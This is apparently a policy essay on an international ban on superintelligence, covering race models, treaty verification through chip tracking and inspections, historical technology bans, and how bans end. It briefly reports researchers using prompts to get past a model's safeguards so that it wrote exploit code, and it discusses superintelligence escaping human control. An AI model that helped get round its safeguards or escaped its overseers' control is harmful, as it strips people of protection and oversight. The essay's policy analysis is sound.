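Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find a similar divide when states choose between careful and accelerated development. Accelerating is always the better choice if:

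(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a careful state still beats an accelerating one, and c is the loss both states bear from the extra danger. When the states choose repeatedly, restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. This is a reason to let people keep using existing AI during a ban, and to negotiate before either side thinks it is about to win.

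### What each side has to believe

A government that prefers mutual restraint will still race if it thinks its rival is too likely to race. With the numbers in the table and a 20 percent risk from superintelligence, it should hold back only if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will too. At a 12 percent risk, just above the threshold, it needs to be 81 percent confident. At a 50 percent risk, 11 percent confidence is enough. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when both sides fear superintelligence more.

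Fear of losing, by contrast, makes a government less willing to keep to a ban. If it thought defeat was as bad as the catastrophe, then at a 20 percent risk it would need to be 80 percent confident that its rival would comply, up from 44 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. Because they regard Chinese dominance as equally bad, they would build it despite knowing that it might kill everyone.

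One state may also be ahead of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and finds that both states are most likely to race when they are nearly level. When one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause while the other races because that is its only chance to overtake. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. With little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas show only the laggard racing when a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be worse than that, the laggard will also pause, provided the leader does.

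The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its writers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In its equations, a state that pauses can still win the race, but more slowly and safely. Its results, like RAND's, therefore apply better to careful development than to a ban that stops everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, the only stable outcome in the paper's main analysis is that the leader slows down to let safety work catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its best model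 can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Developers already keep such secrets, as Anthropic has done with its unreleased models.

All this assumes that both governments see roughly the same danger. MeriTalk reports that Trump has called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX". If he means it, he is deciding as if p were close to zero, and racing is logical for him. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but that reveals little about how large he thinks the risk is.

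### How inspectors could check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors verifying an agreement must establish both that known data centers do only what their owners declare and that nobody has a large hidden data center.

Checking compliance would start at the chip factories. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty plans, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make the main processing part of all AI chips. Inspectors could audit their stock, watch them with cameras and interview employees, while every company along the supply chain recorded who received which chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes these measures, none of which needs new technology. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, might not be able to sign a treaty alongside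 China. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspections of its nuclear plants without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to register. Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments would require owners to report them, and intelligence agencies would look for unreported ones by comparing sales records, electricity use and tips from informants. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips.

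Inspectors would then need access to the registered sites, continuously at first, since nobody can yet check reliably from a distance what a chip is doing. If one country suspected another of hiding a data center, it could ask for a challenge inspection, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council would approve these inspections by consensus, which appears to let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

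Satellites and power records are good for finding large sites. But Koonin's objection applies to satellite images, which can't show what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to better methods.

To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors could do one of the following:

- Use security features in the chips to keep a record of their work. This would reveal the most, but the inspected state owns the chips and might tamper with them, and today's chips are not secure enough to prevent that. Some would need replacing.
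- Attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the intercepted data with what the owner declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centers, but they would first have to build devices that both sides trusted.
- Repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the declared work on a separate trusted computer and see whether the results match. Power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If a data center declared 70 units of computing and its power use implied 95, the owner would have to explain the other 25.

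Scher also suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips. This would make large training runs inefficient but hardly affect the running of finished models, which requires groups to exchange very little data. Better methods for training across distant sites would make this measure less effective.

None of these technical checks is ready. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. However, they expect that a determined state could get around the checks until researchers make substantial progress on many problems, including making casings tamper-proof and detecting hidden flaws in chip designs.

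Governments could already rely on people to look for violations. Employees can report them, inspectors can interview researchers and compare their accounts, and intelligence agencies can recruit informants or intercept messages. The number of people to keep track of is fairly small. Scher counts 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, or perhaps 100,000 people if hardware firms and others are included. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and punishes anyone who talks.

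The same methods would have to enforce MIRI's ban on research, and Scher calls this one of the weak points of the plan. If AI systems took over most of the research, inspectors would have to check whether anyone was using existing models to develop better ones, which is far more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

Inspection also exposes secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. AI in general is a bad candidate for arms control because armies and businesses use the same systems. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would require exceptionally large data centers, which governments could keep separate from their military computers. Their argument holds only while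 training needs so many chips in one place.

### How large a project could stay hidden

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. For groups of chips between those two sizes, enforcement would depend mostly on honest registration, the police and informants.

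A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $30 million and, with cooling, draw about 1.5 megawatts, which could plausibly be attributed to a factory or a university campus. Running at 35 percent of its peak speed, it would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but it would take 46 years to match the computing used for Grok 4. A cluster of 10,000 would need nearly five years and 15 megawatts. A state could therefore probably exceed the agreement's limit without anyone noticing, but it could not easily hide an attempt to go beyond today's frontier with today's methods. Each year, better methods would reduce the computing needed for such an attempt, making it easier to hide.

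Scher fears that both superpowers might set some chips aside before inspectors arrived and assign a few of their best scientists to work with them. A government might do this purely as insurance. But if each side correctly suspected the other of keeping a reserve, both would soon lose the confidence that restraint depends on. A long negotiation would also give both sides time to build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that covert state projects could defeat their agreement, and that world leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

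Open cheating would be easier to detect but not necessarily easier to stop. The agreement leaves existing data centers standing, so a state that expelled the inspectors could start training the same day. With 100,000 H100s, it would match the computing used to train Grok 4 in about five and a half months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their factories would extend that time to a decade or more. They did not propose this because people could then no longer use existing AI.

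### States that refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that a government that understood the danger would want a treaty for its own survival. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. A leader who still disagreed, they say, would face a coalition of powers that had promised to treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

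This works only if governments share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. They concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. By the earlier formula, such a state would prefer to race unless catastrophe was more than 19 times as bad as winning was good. Many experts who worry about AI give odds closer to these than to certainty, so the reckless government that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as misinformed could be following the advice of respectable scientists.

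MIRI's plan for such states begins with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. Scher adds visa bans and asset freezes, which the United Nations has imposed on North Korea, and stricter inspections like those Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal. He cites Stuxnet, a computer attack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, as an example of sabotage, and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as an example of military force. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the American strike as a precedent, and they accept that enforcing a ban could lead to war if the other side escalated.

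In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Katzke and Futerman quote him and question whether enforcement has to go that far. They think the shared fear of conflict may be enough to deter states, and that rational governments with even limited trust in each other would have no reason to cheat. But their argument doesn't cover governments that don't share this fear, and those are the cases where enforcement matters most.

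Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive about the danger of war. A state that expected its rival's superintelligence to overpower its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack before the system was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. It might wrongly expect the fighting to stay limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. In their account, this danger comes from the race itself, so it would exist without a treaty. A treaty could reduce the danger by making each side's intentions clearer, or add to it if a faulty intelligence report led to a strike on a harmless data center.

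Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States have them, so nobody could bomb their data centers with the same confidence. Force might therefore help the two superpowers stop a smaller country, but they would have to comply with the agreement voluntarily.

### Would China follow an American pause?

In mid-September 2026, shortly before introducing his bill with Sanders, Greg Casar told a Politico conference in Washington that America should pause frontier development and seek an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China." MeriTalk reports that he expected the pause to slow China as well, because "Chinese models currently get trained on American models." Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the same conference that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to do the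 same.

Casar's claim about distillation is partly right. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would eventually have no better models to copy. But they are several months behind, and could keep learning from the American models already on sale while they caught up. A pause would therefore end America's lead first, within about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and slow China down only later.

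How much China would slow after that is uncertain. Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 suggests that some Chinese companies depend on distillation, but independent and rival researchers doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3. Chinese companies also have capable researchers and could train new models on the outputs of their own best models. If the aim is to slow China, American companies can block distillation without pausing anything, and they have already started to.

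Guthrie is right that China has no reason to follow an American pause out of gratitude. If China thinks the risk is small, or sees a chance to overtake America, it will probably carry on. It could still accept a treaty out of self-interest, but it would have to fear superintelligence enough to prefer that nobody built it, and believe that America had really stopped. A pause could help convince China that America had stopped, but it would not make China more afraid of superintelligence.

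Casar's bill does little to exploit this, because its pause would end once a new American department had written safety rules, whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman describe a conditional commitment, in which one side promises to hold back for as long as the other does. Such an offer would give China something to lose by racing and let the United States resume if China refused. The United States could not wait much longer than six months for an answer without risking its lead.

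The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, and the next exchange was due by November. Neither arrangement limits training, but if each government heard about the other's accidents directly, it could better judge whether the other was worried enough to stop.

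## What past technology bans show

No government has tried to stop frontier AI everywhere, so people debate whether that could work by comparing AI to other technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call nuclear fission the classic example of a restricted technology, because no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The Atlantic Council instead points to the American campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and against Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which ended in an outright ban.

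Each side has picked a technology that resembles the kind of AI it has in mind. An encryption program is a file that anyone can copy, like a released model. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and scarce equipment, like training a frontier model. It would be fairer to compare every technology on the number of suppliers, how easily outsiders can detect the activity, the startup cost, the commercial and military value, the availability of substitutes, and how far the technology had spread when the ban came.

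In the examples Sandberg gives in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter on steering technology, bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved.

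### Recombinant DNA and edited babies

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that this work, known as recombinant DNA research, might create a dangerous new germ. In 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these experiments used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

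The guidelines matched safety precautions to the danger of each experiment. Scher and colleagues note that the Asilomar recommendations also ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's statement, 33 years after Asilomar, that researchers had done countless experiments without endangering public health. We can't tell from this whether the guidelines prevented accidents or the work was fairly safe anyway. The moratorium imposed little burden. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most of them relied on public grants, and they lost only months. Stanford University applied for a patent on the method during the moratorium, but the first important products were still years away.

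Heritable genome editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Many countries had laws or guidelines against it in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from his project was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade the work, but the penalties were unclear. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

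The rules did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos, and the public learned of it only after the birth, but no rush of imitators followed. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so very few need editing. Sandberg thinks bans on human cloning have held simply because hardly anyone wants it, and low demand probably explains much of the restraint over editing too.

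### Encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a "defense article", alongside weapons. Americans could use it at home, but companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, so many sold foreigners a weakened version. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned the pages. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Sandberg attributes the failure of these controls to the ease of copying code and the growth of trade over the internet.

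The controls did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption, but they shaped ordinary products for years. Some websites still accepted the weakened version in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it. A ban on a released AI model might have similar effects. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) advises caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI that is easy to obtain but may be very dangerous.

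### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the layer was thinning sharply over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

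When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, CFCs were in homes all over the world, but the protocol mainly restricted making and trading them, so people could keep their refrigerators. MIRI's proposed agreement would similarly restrict training but let people keep existing models. An important difference is that a developer can use a released model to train another, whereas an old refrigerator doesn't help anyone make new CFCs.

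The protocol had other advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A few chemical companies, led by DuPont, made much of the supply and could profit from selling the replacements. Cheating also left evidence in the air, which, as Koonin points out, a training run does not. When emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down.

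### Nuclear and biological weapons

Keeping nuclear technology secret did not work for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites a study of how Soviet spies got through the security of the American bomb project. An early attempt at shared control also failed. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

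The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious than a total ban. By then the superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

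*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors among the strongest precedents for governing AI. They are a good precedent for keeping a technology from spreading, partly because centrifuges and enriched uranium are hard to get. But a ban on superintelligence would first have to restrain the leaders, the United States and China, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building new nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect. American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan a partial substitute for their own bombs, and it is hard to see who could offer the leading AI powers anything similar.

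The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, required every member to give up biological weapons entirely, but it provided no inspectors. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

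Factories for germ weapons can look like factories for vaccines or antibiotics, so satellite pictures couldn't show what a building was for. They can't show what a data center is used for either. Sandberg still thinks the taboo against biological weapons has limited their spread. But the Soviet Union hid most of its huge program for well over a decade from a rival that had strong reasons to look for it, which is a serious warning for anyone planning an AI treaty. MIRI's plan tries to prevent this kind of concealment by having inspectors track chips from the factory. Biological weapons have no component as hard to make as those chips.

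### Comparing the cases

| Case | Suppliers | Detection | Cost of entry | Value | Substitutes | Spread at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories | Hard, though scientists published | Low for a laboratory | Mostly in the future | Safer experiments | Very limited | Held for months, then guidelines |
| Strong encryption | Any good programmer | Very hard | Almost nothing | High for business and spying | Only weaker encryption | Wide by the late 1990s | Mostly dropped in 2000 |
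| CFCs | A few large companies | Possible from air samples | A chemical plant | High for industry | Good ones within years | Worldwide | Production nearly ended |
| Nuclear weapons | A few states | Fairly easy for large plants | Very high | Enormous for armies | An ally's protection | Five states | Nine states today |
| Biological weapons | States with skilled laboratories | Hard | Moderate | Uncertain for armies | Other weapons | Several states | Massive Soviet cheating |
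| Heritable editing | Skilled fertility researchers | Hard | Low | Small so far | Testing embryos | No known births | At least three births |

CFCs were the most widespread of the six technologies, and the ban on them worked best. A ban on something widely used can therefore work if governments can restrict production and people can buy a substitute. With encryption, there was no production to restrict, because every copy was as good as the original. None of the six cases shows governments giving up something that had great commercial and military value and no good substitute.

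### How researchers chose their cases

These six cases are famous partly because they ended dramatically, so we can't use them to estimate how often bans work. Larger collections of cases depend less on famous stories, but they have selection problems too.

AI Impacts looked for technologies that someone could have profited from but gave up because they might harm other people. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers brainstormed, asked others, searched written work and then chose promising examples. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists three cases that they investigated in this way and many more that they did not, including CFCs and human genetic engineering. Because the researchers were looking for examples of restraint, the list can't be used to estimate how often restraint fails.

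The three investigated cases are still striking. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises them:

- Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
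- Safety rules have made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build in the United States, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethical rules discouraged it until several vaccines already had approval.

In these cases, social norms and domestic regulation were enough to make people forgo large benefits, without an arms control treaty. However, Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. The benefits of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to everyone, so no company was turning down a trillion dollars. AI companies can charge for what they build, which makes the temptation much stronger.

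He also found that limiting the use of a technology can slow its improvement. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, and costs began to rise. A ban on releasing AI models might slow progress by cutting off revenue and experience with customers. But Anthropic already uses unreleased models to develop better ones, so a ban would probably slow AI less than regulation and public opposition slowed nuclear power.

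The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a much longer list, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he points out that many people had considered some of these technologies inevitable. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs, for example, and abandoned most of them. He also thinks we underestimate restraint, because an unbuilt technology leaves few records and people later assume it would never have worked.

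However, Maas's list mixes very different motives. Cost helped to end plans for nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. By his own account, only a few cases seem to reflect genuine concern about danger, treaty commitments or public opinion. Technologies that people dropped because they were slow or expensive are little evidence of whether governments would give up AI for safety.

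Sandberg's survey is a useful check because it includes bans that failed. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the years between 1886 and 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. Recreational drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of policing around the world. Sandberg writes of even the more successful examples that "none of the bans have been watertight." A 2006 American law worked fairly well without stopping gamblers directly, by barring banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get around it, but it kept a large American market from growing. It is a good precedent for keeping a released model out of the economy, as Mollick suggests.

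Though biased, these collections of examples show that people sometimes leave valuable technologies undeveloped for decades, which contradicts the strongest claims that technology is inevitable. They also help explain how restraint came about in particular cases. But we can't use them to estimate the odds that a ban on AI would work. Hatz reports a similar warning about nuclear history, which happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone under a different treaty.

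### Where AI fits

AI needs two columns, one for running released models and one for training new frontier models:

| Feature | Running released models | Training new frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Anyone with a copy | Perhaps twenty developers, who depend on a few chip companies |
| Detection | Very hard on private machines, easier at large hosts | Large data centers are visible, but not what they compute |
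| Cost of entry | Nothing for a small model, $100,000 or more for the largest | Hundreds of millions of dollars, though falling |
| Value | High for business, and useful to attackers | Potentially enormous for companies and armies |
| Substitutes | Hosted models and older software | Existing models and specialised AI, but perhaps nothing for a military lead |
| Spread | Worldwide | A few organisations in a few countries |

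Released models are most like encryption, and a ban on possessing them would probably have the same result as restrictions on encryption. Training a frontier model is closer to enriching uranium or making CFCs, because all three depend on a few large suppliers. Vermeer similarly suggests that a broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor.

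Even for training, the comparison has limits. Scher, who supports a treaty, says the precedents show only that governments have done similar things before, not that a treaty would be normal or easy. He points out that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most AI. He also says civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI, because making it more useful tends to make it more dangerous. Nuclear power stations, by contrast, mostly run on uranium that a country would have to enrich much further to build a bomb.

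Private ownership has some advantages for a ban. Governments routinely regulate companies, and DuPont gave up CFCs without a war. But companies can lobby, and the AI industry has far more money at stake than the makers of CFCs did. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's market value, which was $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because market value reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Nvidia's annual sales were about $130 billion at the time, which is still thirteen times the CFC figure before adjusting for inflation. The AI industry was also growing quickly, while CFC makers had less to lose from a ban because they expected to sell replacements.

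Private funding also makes it harder for governments to restrict research by withholding money, as they have often done in biology. Scher notes that in 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but did not forbid them. When Congress cut off federal money for research that destroyed human embryos, private donors and some states paid for it instead. Losing a federal research grant would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, so a government would have to forbid the work.

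The most serious difference Scher identifies between AI and the earlier cases is that people do not yet agree that AI is dangerous. By the time governments acted on CFCs, scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer over Antarctica, and everyone who negotiated about nuclear weapons knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Finke argues that the fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. Hacking incidents involving AI have alarmed some of the industry's leaders but have not persuaded Trump.

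One of the differences Scher identifies would make a ban easier. A country that builds nuclear weapons gains an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would also kill the people who built it. Only governments that believe this would lose their reason to cheat.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a complete halt for decades, partly because new leaders might abandon an agreement. He still thinks limited or temporary success could be valuable. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the paper gives only his own views.

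How well a ban has to work depends on its purpose. Korzekwa points out that most technologies become more dangerous as they become more numerous, so two nuclear power plants are about twice as worrying as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Non-proliferation is a success if nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of twenty, and three gene-edited children do not threaten humanity. If one superintelligence would be fatal, a permanent ban would have to work better than any of these bans did, including the one on CFCs, which someone in China violated for several years before the authorities put a stop to it. A ban that only has to delay superintelligence while researchers work on safety could still work despite some cheating, as long as nobody cheated on the scale of a frontier training run.

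## How a ban could be lifted

Governments have little experience lifting bans on AI. Italy let ChatGPT return after four weeks in 2023. In June 2026, the US government lifted restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models 18 days after imposing them.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

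The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

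The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

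Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in return, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and that this classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards for the government and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

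Anthropic disputes that the technique revealed any unusual danger. It says every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took a useful model away from everyone for more than two weeks without denying attackers much.

The order shows that a government can have a closed model switched off within hours, and that the developer can restore it almost as quickly. But the order did not forbid training, and Anthropic kept its weights, chips and staff. After a training ban lasting several years, a company might have to rebuild its research teams before it could make progress again.

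The dispute was also fairly easy to settle because the government objected to a particular behaviour, and Anthropic could measure how often it still happened. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques, so Fable 5 might never have returned if the government had demanded that.

### What would end each proposal

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once the new department was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models. Only another law could undo the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, even if researchers found a safe method.

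Whether the pause ends depends on the government's preparations, not on the state of safety research. A president who wanted faster progress could appoint officials who would write lenient rules within months. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, and the pause would continue without anyone deciding to extend it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes a 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months." Senator Hawley's evaluation program, which is not a ban, would expire after seven years unless renewed, according to LegisTrack.

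MIRI's proposed agreement has the most demanding conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for:

- several years of success in alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend
- agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of powerful AI
- an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously

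Leaders could also make lifting a ban depend on requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI's proposed agreement includes a review conference every three years, but fundamental changes would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place by refusing consent. Either could also leave the agreement on 12 months' notice.

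| Restriction | What would end it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the 2023 letter | At least six months passing | Developers can resume |
| Sanders–Casar pause | A working department with rules and a review process | The pause continues |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | A new law | The ban continues |
| Data center moratorium | A law containing safeguards | The moratorium continues |
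| MIRI agreement | American and Chinese consent, or the withdrawal of a leading power | The agreement continues |

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the strongest supporters of a ban, but they say in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on their book's website, that monitoring can't and shouldn't last forever. They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that somebody would get around the ban. They also want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

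Their preferred way to end the ban is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, until researchers can build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. This could take a very long time. If it relied on editing embryos, many countries would first have to relax their laws, and the children would need decades to grow up and become researchers. Somebody would also have to decide when people had become intelligent enough for the ban to end.

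### The fear that a ban would never end

A condition that sounds temporary can keep a ban in place for decades. In 1976, California banned new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of the most dangerous waste. The law was still in force in 2025, and the country had no permanent site for that waste.

Proving that superintelligence is safe may be harder than burying waste. The officials enforcing a ban would also have an incentive to doubt any evidence for ending it, because their jobs might depend on the ban. The public would blame them if they lifted the ban and a disaster followed, but probably not if keeping it delayed a cure by ten years.

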